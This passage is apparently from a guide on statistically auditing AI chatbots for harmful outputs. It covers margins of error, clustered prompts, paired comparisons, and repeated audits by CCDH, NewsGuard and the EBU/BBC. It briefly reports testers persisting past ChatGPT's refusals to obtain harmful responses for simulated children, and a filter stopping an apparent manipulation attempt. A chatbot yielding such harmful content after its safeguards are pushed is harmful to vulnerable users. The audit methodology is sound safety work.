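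*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on real conversations. The chatbot, jAImes, gives patients and relatives in Germany information drawn from 221 selected documents. A judge model assessed all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days of operation and rated 1,803 (88.6%) good.

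The judge also flagged 212 conversations for human review, and negative user feedback added 12 more. One of the researchers read all 224 and passed 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical failures. The neurologists also read 100 conversations chosen at random from those rated good. Four contained critical errors, all about medicines, such as an inappropriate drug recommendation for a patient with Parkinson's dementia.

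If 4% of all 1,803 good-rated conversations contained such errors, that would be about 72 conversations. Because the sample had only 100 conversations, the true number could plausibly be from about 29 to 177. Even 29 is well above the five failures found through flagging. Lange and colleagues warn against adding the four errors in the sample to the five flagged failures to get an overall rate, because they selected the two groups of conversations differently.

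Three of the five flagged failures involved users who expressed suicidal thoughts. In two, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but otherwise handled the crisis poorly, and in the third it offered no crisis support. The neurologists found no failure of this kind in the 100 good-rated conversations, but zero in 100 is compatible with a true share of up to about 3.6%.

The study also shows why severity grades are useful, because its "critical" category covers very different failures. One of the five critical cases was false information about a clinical trial and its lead researcher's employer. In another, a content filter interrupted an exchange after an apparent attempt to manipulate the chatbot, and some auditors would count that interruption as a safeguard working.

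The team describes the judge, Mistral Medium, as independent because it was not part of the chatbot. But a smaller model from the same company drafted the chatbot's answers from the documents, so the two models may share gaps in medical knowledge. That could help explain why all the errors the judge missed in the sample were factual.

The chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that runs it co-wrote the study, but neither judged individual conversations. The two neurologists who did had no ties to the developer or the foundation. They had no training session beforehand. Each read a different half of the 100 conversations, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. Lange and colleagues plan to have both neurologists read some of the same conversations in future rounds.

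## Calculating the margin of error and comparing products

After labelling the responses, an auditor calculates the percentage labelled harmful. Other prompts on the same subjects would have given a different percentage, and the same prompts might also give a different one if sent again the next day. The margin of error estimates how large these differences are likely to be. Readers can calculate it quickly from a published total, but the result is badly wrong when a test repeats its prompts.

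### The margin for a single rate

An auditor sends a chatbot 200 different prompts, once each, and labels 60 of the responses harmful, so the test rate is 30%. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of responses. This comes to 6.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%. If the auditor kept drawing new samples from the pool and calculating new intervals, about 95% of those intervals would contain the pool's true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

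The formula fails close to 0% and 100%. Perplexity assisted the user in all 72 of its responses in *Killer Apps*, and the formula gives that result a margin of zero, as if a refusal were impossible. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software offers, gives a more sensible range of 95% to 100%. But like the formula, it wrongly assumes that the responses were independent, meaning that one result gives no clue to the next.

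### Why 1,200 responses can count as 80

For *Fake Friend*'s 638 harmful responses out of 1,200, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.8 points. These responses weren't independent either, because CCDH sent each of its 60 prompts 20 times. According to *Fake Friend*, only 36 of the prompts drew any harmful responses, and 89% of the responses to those 36 were harmful. The first few responses to a prompt were therefore usually enough to predict whether the rest would be harmful.

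The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if every prompt always gets the same result. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the test rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

CCDH's totals don't give the number of harmful responses for each prompt, but they do set a lower limit on ρ, which is roughly the share of the variance that lies between prompts. That share is smallest if all 36 prompts had the same rate of 0.886. In that case:

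- the variance between prompts is 0.6 × 0.886² − 0.532² = 0.188
- the total variance is 0.532 × 0.468 = 0.249
- ρ is 0.188 / 0.249, or about 0.75
- the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.75, or about 15

Dividing 1,200 by 15 gives 80, so the test provides about as much information as 80 independent responses. The margin of error is then 11 points either way, and the interval runs from 42% to 64%. If about 32 prompts drew harmful responses nearly every time and the rest hardly ever did, ρ would be close to 1 and the margin would be about 13 points.

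An auditor who has the result for each prompt can use a method called the bootstrap instead of the formulas. A computer draws 60 prompts at random from the list, allowing the same prompt to come up more than once, and takes all 20 responses to each. It calculates the rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It must draw whole prompts, because drawing single responses would again treat responses to the same prompt as independent.

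The right margin also depends on whether a repeat of the test would use the same prompts. If CCDH had sent the same 60 prompts to the same model again, the rate would probably have changed by less than two points, since only the model's randomness would have differed. If it had written 60 new prompts in the same way, the rate could easily have moved by 11 points. The 2.8-point margin is therefore too wide for a repeat with the same prompts and too narrow for one with new prompts.

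Even an 11-point margin is too narrow for estimating how often teenagers receive harmful responses. CCDH's researchers chose the prompts by hand, so at best the margin reflects how much the result would vary across other lists the same people might have written. It doesn't account for how those prompts differ from the messages teenagers send.

Clustering also weakens comparisons within the test. ChatGPT's responses were harmful 66% of the time for eating disorders and 44% for suicide and self-harm. With 400 responses on each subject, the quick calculation gives a difference of 22 points, give or take 7. But each subject had only 20 prompts. If prompts varied as much within each subject as they did across the whole list, the margin is about 27 points, so the test doesn't establish that ChatGPT's safeguards were weaker on eating disorders.

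### More prompts and fewer repeats

Because of the design effect, an auditor who can label 1,200 responses should collect them from as many different prompts as possible. The table assumes a rate of 53% and a ρ of 0.75, as in Fake Friend.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Equivalent independent responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 12.6 points |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 79 | 11.0 points |
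| 240 | 5 | 1,200 | 300 | 5.6 points |
| 600 | 2 | 1,200 | 686 | 3.7 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2.8 points |

Sending the 60 prompts 20 times instead of once adds 1,140 responses to label but narrows the margin of error by less than two percentage points. Further repeats would narrow it very little, because the responses could never provide more information than 60 / 0.75, or 80, independent responses, however many times CCDH sent the prompts.

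The new prompts must differ in more than wording. Six hundred prompts made by rewording 60 originals ten times each still form 60 clusters, although responses to reworded prompts may vary more than responses to exact repeats.

Some repetition is worthwhile, because an auditor can estimate ρ from two responses per prompt but not from one. Repeats also help catch prompts that draw harmful responses only occasionally. If a prompt does so one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, and 20 attempts will miss it only 12% of the time. In October 2023, *Stochastic lies* put 28 prompts about Russia's war in Ukraine to three chatbots, four times each. The repeats showed that the same chatbot could give an accurate answer on one run and a false one on the next.

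### Rare outputs and results of zero

When a test finds no harmful outputs, the true rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent responses contain no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who finds nothing harmful in 300 responses can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. (The 3.6% limit given earlier for zero failures in 100 Parkinson's conversations is slightly higher than the rule's 3% because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side.)

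Repeating prompts also weakens this result. If 60 prompts sent 20 times each produce nothing harmful, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/1,200, or 0.25%, for those 60 prompts. For other prompts like them, the limit could be as high as 3/60, or 5%, because one in 20 untested prompts might produce a harmful output every time.

To measure a rare output, an auditor needs far more responses than most tests collect. Suppose harmful outputs occur in about one conversation in 1,000, and the auditor wants to measure that rate to within half its size, so that the interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.5 per 1,000. Rearranging the formula for the margin gives

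n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0005² ≈ 15,400

Those 15,400 conversations would contain only about 15 harmful outputs. If several conversations came from each user and the design effect were 2, the auditor would need 30,800. To compare two products, with an 80% chance of detecting that one fails twice in 1,000 conversations and the other only once, the auditor would need about 23,500 independent conversations from each. A prompt-based test with a few hundred responses can't reliably detect a difference that small, so an auditor with a small budget should study failures that are common under the test conditions.

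### Comparing products on the same prompts

To compare products fairly, the auditor should give each one the same prompts, through the same kind of interface, with equivalent settings. The auditor should also test the products over the same days, switching between them throughout. If one product is tested in March and another in May, an update or a news event in April could explain a difference in their results. Labellers should see the responses in a mixed order, without product names.

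Using the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise, as long as the auditor analyses the results in pairs, prompt by prompt. In this invented example, two chatbots have each answered the same 200 prompts once.

| | B harmful | B not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 50 | 30 | 80 (40%) |
| A not harmful | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 62 (31%) | 138 | 200 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 158 prompts on which both chatbots had the same result, since they don't help determine which is worse. Of the other 42, chatbot A alone failed on 30 and chatbot B alone on 12. If the two were equally likely to fail, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The difference is 9 points with a paired margin of 6.2, which puts it between about 3 and 15. If the auditor instead treated the results as two separate samples, the margin would be 9.3 points, too wide to rule out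 that the chatbots are equally safe.

The paired test shows a clear difference between the two chatbots, even though their separate intervals, 33% to 47% and 25% to 37%, overlap. Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie, although readers often assume they do.

When each product answers each prompt several times, the auditor can calculate a rate per prompt for each product and subtract one from the other. Basing the margin of error on how much these differences vary between prompts accounts for both pairing and repetition. *Stochastic lies* used a test that ignores both and treats all 336 responses as independent. It compared the share of accurate responses from Google Bard (73%), Perplexity (64%) and Bing Chat (56%), and found that differences this large would arise by chance only twice in 1,000 tries. Accounting for repetition alone would remove the statistical significance if the design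 effect were above about 1.6, but accounting for pairing would strengthen it. Telling which effect is larger would require the results for each prompt.

A short list of prompts can rarely show a small difference between products. In August 2026 NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well, but that the AI summaries above search results may need more caution, depending on the product. With 30 questions answered once each, a difference between two products is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if one fails at least six questions that the other answered well, even if the reverse never happened. The list therefore can't separate two good products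 that each fail only two or three questions.

### Which differences in Killer Apps survive

In *Killer Apps*, each chatbot gave 72 responses, four for each of 18 scenarios. The four responses for a scenario share a setting and a target, and some are exact repeats. If they were moderately alike, with a ρ of 0.5, the 72 responses would provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. If all four were always the same, the 72 would provide only as much as 18.

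The table shows the margin for several differences under each assumption. According to Gizmodo, Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases, so it assisted in at most 23. By the same calculation, My AI assisted in at most 33.

| Comparison | Difference | Margin if independent | Margin if ρ = 0.5 | Margin if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (100%) and Meta AI (97%), assisted | 3 points | 4 | 6 | 8 |
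| Meta AI (97%) and ChatGPT (61%), assisted | 36 points | 12 | 19 | 24 |
| ChatGPT (61%) and Claude (at most 32%), assisted | At least 29 points | 16 | 25 | 31 |
| ChatGPT (61%) and My AI (at most 46%), assisted | At least 15 points | 16 | 25 | 32 |
| Claude (68%) and My AI (54%), refused | 14 points | 16 | 25 | 32 |

Meta AI's higher rate than ChatGPT's survives every assumption. ChatGPT's higher rate than Claude's survives unless the responses in each scenario were almost identical. The order of Perplexity and Meta AI rests on two responses, and Claude's lead over My AI in refusals is uncertain even if all the responses were independent. (Its lead in discouraging violence is large enough to be safe.)

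These margins treat the chatbots as separate samples, so they are probably too wide. A paired analysis normally needs the results for each scenario, but the totals are enough to compare Perplexity with ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not assist in 28 responses. With four responses per scenario, those 28 must come from at least seven scenarios, and Perplexity assisted every time in those scenarios. Perplexity therefore did worse than ChatGPT in at least seven scenarios and better in none. If the two were equally likely to do worse in a scenario, a result this one-sided would occur less than 2% of the time, however similar the responses within each scenario were.

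The margins also make the "eight in ten" headline less certain. With a ρ of 0.5, ChatGPT's interval runs from about 43% to 79%, so it might have fallen below the 50% threshold on another 18 scenarios written in the same way. My AI might have risen above it. Publishing the ten rates with their margins would be safer than counting how many exceed the threshold.

### How far to trust a ranking

A ranking of ten products contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally safe and an auditor tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would, on average, differ "significantly" by chance. An auditor can apply a stricter standard to each pair, for example with Holm's method, or name the few comparisons that matter before the test begins.

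Identical products can also score differently by chance. If ten chatbots all had a true rate of 50% and each received its own 72 independent prompts, the best and worst scores would differ by 18 points on average, so a newspaper could still name a best and a worst product.

The bootstrap can show how stable a ranking is. The computer ranks the products again after each draw of prompts or scenarios, and the auditor reports the range of places that each product usually occupied. If a report lists a product as "between third and seventh" instead of "fifth", a parent can see that the products in the middle of the table are hard to tell apart. The auditor can also sort the products into a few groups without ranking the products within each group.

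### Adjusting for the mix of situations

The ranking of two products can also reverse when the mix of subjects changes, just as it can when the mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts changes. For example, if an auditor tests products A and B on prompts about self-harm and drugs, which product ranks higher can depend on the share of prompts about each subject.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
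| Harmful, self-harm prompts | 10% | 30% |
| Harmful, drug prompts | 60% | 30% |
| Overall, equal weights | 35% | 30% |
| Overall, 80% self-harm and 20% drugs | 20% | 30% |

Standardisation means multiplying each subject's rate by a chosen share and adding the results. For A, an 80/20 mix gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. A looks safer with this mix, but B looks safer with equal weights. The two products have the same overall rate when self-harm makes up 60% of the mix. Publishing that figure lets readers see which product looks safer given their own view of how people use chatbots.

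Standardisation matters most when two audits used different mixes of prompts. An auditor who tested product A with the 80/20 mix, in which most prompts concern self-harm, would report a rate of 20%, while one who reversed the shares would report 50%. Applying the same weights to both sets of results would remove the apparent disagreement.

The margin of error changes with the weights too. If each product received 100 independent prompts on each subject, A's advantage on self-harm would be 20 points, give or take 11, and B's advantage on drugs would be 30 points, give or take 13. But with equal weights, B's overall lead would be 5 points, give or take 8. The auditor would have good evidence of a difference on each subject but no clear winner overall, so the report should give the results by subject first.

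An auditor should choose the weights before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be easy to pick weights that favour a preferred product. Equal weights are also a choice. Fake Friend gave a third of its prompts to each of its subjects, so its 53% is an average for a hypothetical population that asks about all three equally often. If a test has no prompts about delusions, reweighting the results won't show how the products handle them.

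### A large comparison of news answers

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest chatbot comparisons in which every tester followed the same procedure. The testers counted faults in answers about the news, but the design would also suit an audit of harmful outputs.

For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, translated where necessary. The questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", were based on what people type into search engines. The broadcasters used the free consumer versions with default settings, started a new chat for each question, and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June.

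The 271 journalists who rated the answers were not told which assistant had written them. They judged each answer on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, opinion added by the assistant, and context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Each broadcaster's project team then checked every significant issue, and the central team rechecked the data.

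Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The EBU's web page about the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, mentions more than 3,000 answers. That total includes 353 answers to extra questions that some broadcasters added. The EBU and BBC rightly left these out of the comparison between assistants.

| Answers with significant issues | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
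|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy | 14% | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| Context | 13% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini's overall result is 39 points worse than the next assistant's, far more than any plausible margin of error. Copilot and ChatGPT are effectively tied. Perplexity's 6-point lead over ChatGPT is just outside the quick margin of 5 points, and a paired analysis of the 30 questions could confirm the lead or show that it is within the margin of error.

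Gemini was the worst assistant overall but had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy. It came last because it often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything, or gave no links at all. Someone who wants to check claims has good reason to avoid an assistant that does this, but the 76% doesn't mean that Gemini got three quarters of its facts wrong. Its accuracy may look better than it was, because journalists find it harder to check an answer without links.

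The wording of the questions may have added to Gemini's problem. Testers began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without using its articles. People who ask about the news without that instruction might see fewer false attributions. The broadcasters also lifted the blocks that many of them use to keep AI companies from accessing their articles, so the assistants had material they would normally lack.

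As with Fake Friend, the number of answers makes the 45% look more precise than it is. The quick margin for 2,709 answers is 2 points. But the answers came in 23 sets, one for each broadcaster plus a second from Finland's Yle, which tested in both Finnish and Swedish. The share with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across the sets. If the other sets are spread fairly evenly around the average, the margin is at least 4 points. The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with a larger share of simple factual questions would have given a lower overall rate.

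The gap between 26% and 67% is too large to be chance, which would typically spread the results from 23 sets of this size over about 18 percentage points. The assistants might be much worse in some languages, or equally, some journalists might be stricter, since each broadcaster's staff rated only their own set. The organisers gave everyone the same definitions, examples and training videos to reduce differences in strictness, but they warn that the study wasn't designed to compare countries or languages. Bilingual journalists from different broadcasters could rate some of the same answers to separate the two explanations.

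Strict or lenient rating distorts the comparison between assistants much less, because every broadcaster rated all four and a strict one would have marked them all down. The main remaining risk is that journalists recognised an assistant by its style, such as Copilot's short answers or Gemini's missing links.

The 45% also gives each set of answers roughly equal weight, so the Lithuanian set counts as much as any one of the four English-language sets. Weighting the sets by how many people in each language get news from chatbots would produce a figure closer to what users experience. In the BBC's own set, which included its extra questions, 37% of answers had a significant issue, and 47% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with 72% across all sets.

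The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. The published counts for each assistant and criterion show how the headline figure breaks down, but not whether a neutral panel would have set the same threshold for "significant". The figure also describes products that are now out of date, yet Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45% in July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers.

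## Comparing results over time

A company may replace the model behind a chatbot soon after an audit, so the auditor has to repeat the test to find out whether the product has become safer. If the second result differs, a change in either the product or the test may explain it. Both changed over the course of two series of audits: CCDH's three reports on how often ChatGPT gives harmful outputs about self-harm and related subjects, and NewsGuard's tests of chatbots on false news claims, which began in 2024.

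### CCDH's three reports on ChatGPT

| Report | Date | Tested | Responses labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend* | August 2025 | GPT-4o, 60 prompts sent 20 times each | 53% |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety* | October 2025 | GPT-4o, 120 prompts | 43% |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety* | October 2025 | GPT-5, the same 120 prompts | 53% |
| *Safety Not Found* | November 2026 | ChatGPT with simulated child users | 41%, or 82% when testers tried to get round refusals |

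Depending on which of these figures are compared, ChatGPT appears to have stayed the same (53% for GPT-4o in August, 53% for GPT-5 in October), become less safe (43% to 53% within the October report) or become safer (53% to 41% a year later).

CCDH ran the October test after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses and GPT-4o gave 52. But GPT-4o had scored 53% in the August report, so its rate changed by ten points between the two tests, about as much as the gap between the models. CCDH had doubled the number of prompts, and the different list could easily explain that change. The margin of error on the change is about 14 points, allowing for the repeated prompts in *Fake Friend*.

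GPT-4o itself may also have changed. *Fake Friend* reports using "Chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that OpenAI could attach to a newer version at any time. In August, 47% of GPT-4o's harmful responses, and at least 25% of all its responses, suggested a way to continue the conversation. In October, that share was 9%. A new list of prompts seems unlikely to cause so large a drop, so the model, its settings or CCDH's definition of a follow-up had probably changed too. CCDH's finding that GPT-5 almost always invited the user to continue still holds, because its 99% is far above GPT-4o's figure in either month.

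CCDH's own slides add to the confusion by giving the *Fake Friend* result as 43%, which is GPT-4o's October figure (Kaun, 2026). Anyone who saw only the slides would think that GPT-4o had scored the same in two separate tests and that the method was highly repeatable.

The 2026 result is even harder to compare with the earlier ones. Newsroom America's summary of *Safety Not Found* gives no number of prompts, model version or labelling method. It does show that CCDH had changed the scope, testing parental notifications, safeguards on self-harm and suicide, and behaviour meant to reduce emotional dependence, all with simulated children. The 53% in *Fake Friend* came from API prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, with no account age. OpenAI had also launched its teen protections three months before the 2026 report. A fall from 53% to 41% could therefore reflect a safer model,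 the teen settings, easier prompts or more lenient labels. Even if CCDH had sent 120 prompts under the same conditions as in October 2025, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 12 points, as large as the fall.

The part of *Fake Friend* that used the app may be the closest match to the 2026 test. Testers who persisted after refusals got at least one harmful response to 45 of 60 prompts, or 75%, compared with 82% in 2026. This difference doesn't establish that ChatGPT became worse, because the first figure is a share of prompts and the second a share of responses, and seven points is well within the margin of error for 60 prompts. The reports are good evidence that ChatGPT was still producing harmful outputs for simulated children 15 months after *Fake Friend*, but they don't show whether those outputs had become more or less frequent.

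### Did GPT-5 do worse than GPT-4o?

The October comparison avoids most of these problems, because CCDH gave both models the same prompts. The gap is 9 points (52.5% versus 43.3%). If we treat the two sets of responses as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +22 points, so the models might be equally safe.

A paired analysis could give a clearer answer. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses and GPT-4o gave 52, so the prompts on which only GPT-5 failed must outnumber those on which only GPT-4o failed by 11. The published totals don't show how many prompts are in each group. The table lists four possibilities consistent with those totals.

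| Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | Prompts on which they differed | 95% interval for the gap | Chance of so uneven a split if the models were equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 15 | 3 to 15 points | 0.7% |
| 18 | 7 | 25 | 1 to 17 points | 4% |
| 28 | 17 | 45 | −2 to 20 points | 14% |
| 36 | 25 | 61 | −3 to 22 points | 20% |

The gap is statistically significant if the two models' results differed on 25 prompts or fewer. The last row shows roughly what one would expect if GPT-4o's and GPT-5's results on each prompt were unrelated, and its interval is the same as for separate samples.

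*Fake Friend* gives a rough idea of the lowest likely number of prompts on which the two models' results differed. GPT-4o's responses to a repeated prompt were so alike that, if CCDH had sent it the 120 prompts twice, the two sets of results would probably have differed on no more than about 15. GPT-5 is a different model, so the real number is probably higher, and it could be above or below 25. Quinn reports that GPT-5 answered some dangerous prompts that GPT-4o had refused, but calculating the total also requires the number of prompts on which GPT-4o alone did badly. CCDH could make the exact number known by publishing both models' labels for each prompt.

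Even a significant gap would need careful interpretation. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which aim to give as helpful an answer as safety allows. A model that answers part of a dangerous question will produce more borderline responses than one that refuses. CCDH objected that GPT-5's warnings were a token gesture because they often appeared right beside the harmful material. That may be fair, but without severity grades, readers can't tell whether the extra harmful responses were as serious as those from GPT-4o.

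### NewsGuard's yearly audits

NewsGuard's results show the effect of fewer refusals more clearly. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard's testers ask chatbots about false claims in the news, using neutral prompts, leading prompts that assume the claim is true, and malicious prompts. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows of the table follow from its figures.

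| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated false claims nearly twice as often, but they also corrected them more often. NewsGuard sometimes reports a "fail rate", which combines false answers with non-answers. This rate fell from 49% to 35%. For readers worried about the spread of propaganda, the first row is the relevant one, because refusals don't spread it. The last row is more useful for judging how far to trust an answer, and it shows a rise about half as large.

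NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. The chatbots used to decline many questions about recent events, but now they search for an answer and sometimes find a hoax site. This is plausible, but the news also changes between rounds. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* for June 2025 put the false share at 28% and linked it to a surge of breaking stories, including the war between Israel and Iran. The share fell to 20% in July, then rose to 35% in August. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that a quieter month may explain July's improvement, since fact-checkers had time to publish corrections that the chatbots could find.

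The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, which was most of the 17-point rise since August 2024. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, the increase would have been only two points. Averaging several months from each year would give a more reliable comparison.

Results for single products are even less certain. Until August 2025, NewsGuard published only combined monthly results. It then named products because it considered a year of data robust enough. But the published percentages appear to come from single rounds of 30 responses. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, which would be two false responses in 2024 and five in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perplexity's decline is more convincing. According to The Decoder, it corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in almost half its responses a year later. With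 three prompts per claim, 14 false responses out of 30 must involve at least five of the ten claims, compared with none the year before.

The 2025 claims may have been harder. Claude's rate stayed at 10%, which counts against this, but Anthropic also changed Claude during the year, and a better Claude could have scored the same on a harder test.

NewsGuard now publishes its results quarterly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) reports that the May round tested the same 11 products, again with ten false claims. Both announcements name ChatGPT-5.2 but give no version for Claude, Gemini or Grok, so readers can't tell from them whether those products changed between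 January and May.

The August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which chatbots mostly did well, can't extend this series. Its 30 questions were about foreign propaganda that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Some of those falsehoods were eight months old, so fact-checkers had far longer to respond than they have with breaking news.

### What else changes between rounds

Companies often respond to an audit by pointing out that they have replaced the model. Google answered *Killer Apps* by describing the tested version as "an older model that no longer powers Gemini", according to the news agency AFP. Google also said that in its own review, the current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of prompts and gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web offers. The new model may well be safer, but Google's review can't be compared with CCDH's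 rate because Google applied its own standard, which excludes publicly available information. CCDH and CNN could check by sending the same prompts to the new model and labelling the responses as before.

A test result for a model that has since been replaced still describes what people received at the time. A claim about ChatGPT's safety in 2025 needs evidence from 2025, and CCDH says its *Fake Friend* research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. But a parent choosing a chatbot today needs a newer test.

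Publishing the prompts can also change later results. CCDH printed all 60 prompts in an appendix to *Fake Friend*, which lets readers judge whether the prompts are realistic but also lets OpenAI correct the responses to them without improving the responses to similar ones. Meta said after *Killer Apps* that it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified". A fix limited to the published prompts would protect users who write the same thing, but the lower rate of harmful responses to those prompts would exaggerate the improvement for everyone else.

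A chatbot with web search may find the audit itself or articles about it, which could improve its answers. A fact check on the same subject could also help, though not reliably. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and multiple models gave misinformation both times.

Even a single organisation can change how it labels responses. In *Fake Friend*, CCDH counted a response as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. In a test of GPT-5 the following month, it counted information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, and anything that presented these behaviours as positive or normal. Labellers could disagree over whether a poem that romanticises self-harm meets the first definition, but it clearly meets the second. Even if the definition stays the same,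 new staff may apply it more strictly, and experienced staff may become less easily shocked.

New features are part of the product, so an auditor should include their effects in the result, but it helps to know which feature caused a change. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* calls the launch of the teen version a "natural experiment". OpenAI was introducing the new features gradually, so the institute confirmed that each account had them before repeating its prompts. Running the prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would also have helped to separate the effect of the teen settings from that of any change to the underlying model. References to a crisis hotline fell by ten points on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. If they had fallen by the same amount on adult accounts, the teen settings would be an unlikely cause.

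### Designing a test that can be repeated

An auditor who hopes to report a trend should divide the prompts into a fixed core and a rotating part. The auditor uses the same core prompts in every round and keeps them secret. The auditor writes new prompts for the rotating part each round by the same procedure, then publishes them with the results so that outsiders can judge what the test is like.

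The core can't remain completely secret, because the company receives every prompt the auditor sends. The auditor can reduce the risk by keeping the conversations out of training, as CCDH did, and by not announcing test dates. Slang and products mentioned in the core will go out of date. When the auditor replaces some prompts, it should run the old and new versions in the same round to measure how much the replacement alone changes the rate.

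The auditor also needs to save every response, because a company may withdraw the model that produced it. In each new round, labellers should receive a random sample of old responses mixed with the new ones, without dates or product names. Suppose a team labelled 40% of the responses harmful last year, and this year's team labels 34% of the same responses harmful. If this year's team also labels 34% of the new responses harmful, the product hasn't improved and the apparent six-point fall comes from the labelling. CCDH could still repair part of its series this way if it has kept its 2025 responses.

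Judge models need the same check. If the company behind the judge updates it, the labels may shift without warning, so a judge with downloadable weights is safer. The same applies to any model that simulates the user in long conversations.

The auditor should record the time, the displayed model name, the account type and the settings for every response. If the company changes the model partway through a round, the auditor can then analyse the responses before and after the change separately. An API test of a particular model should use a dated version if the company offers one. A name such as "latest" is suitable only for testing whatever the company currently provides.

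### How a reference model separates the two causes

A reference model is an unchanging model that the auditor retests in every round. The auditor downloads and stores its weights, then runs the model with the same software and settings each time. If the model's rate of harmful outputs changes by more than chance would explain, the test must have changed.

GPT-4o happened to serve as a reference in CCDH's October test. Its rate was ten points lower than in August, so the October test may have been easier, and GPT-5's 53% on it may be a worse result than GPT-4o's 53% in August, even though ChatGPT's headline rate was the same. GPT-4o is a poor reference because OpenAI can alter or withdraw it. A downloaded model tested in all three rounds would have made the 41% from 2026 much easier to interpret.

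In the following invented audit, the core and the rotating part each contain 200 prompts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, core prompts | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| Reference model, rotating prompts | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Product, core prompts | 40% | 23% | −17 points |
| Product, rotating prompts | 40% | 28% | −12 points |

Without the reference model, the auditor would report that the product's overall rate had fallen from 40% to about 26%. The reference model did not change and received the same core prompts in both rounds, so the five-point fall in its rate on those prompts probably comes from more lenient labelling. Its rate on the rotating prompts fell 12 points. Labelling accounts for five of those points, and the other seven suggest that the new prompts were easier.

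Subtracting the reference model's change from the product's gives the change in the product itself:

- core prompts: −17 − (−5) = −12 points
- rotating prompts: −12 − (−12) = 0 points

The product seems to have improved only on the prompts it had received before. The company may have found the core prompts in its records and corrected the responses to them, while users with similar problems saw no benefit.

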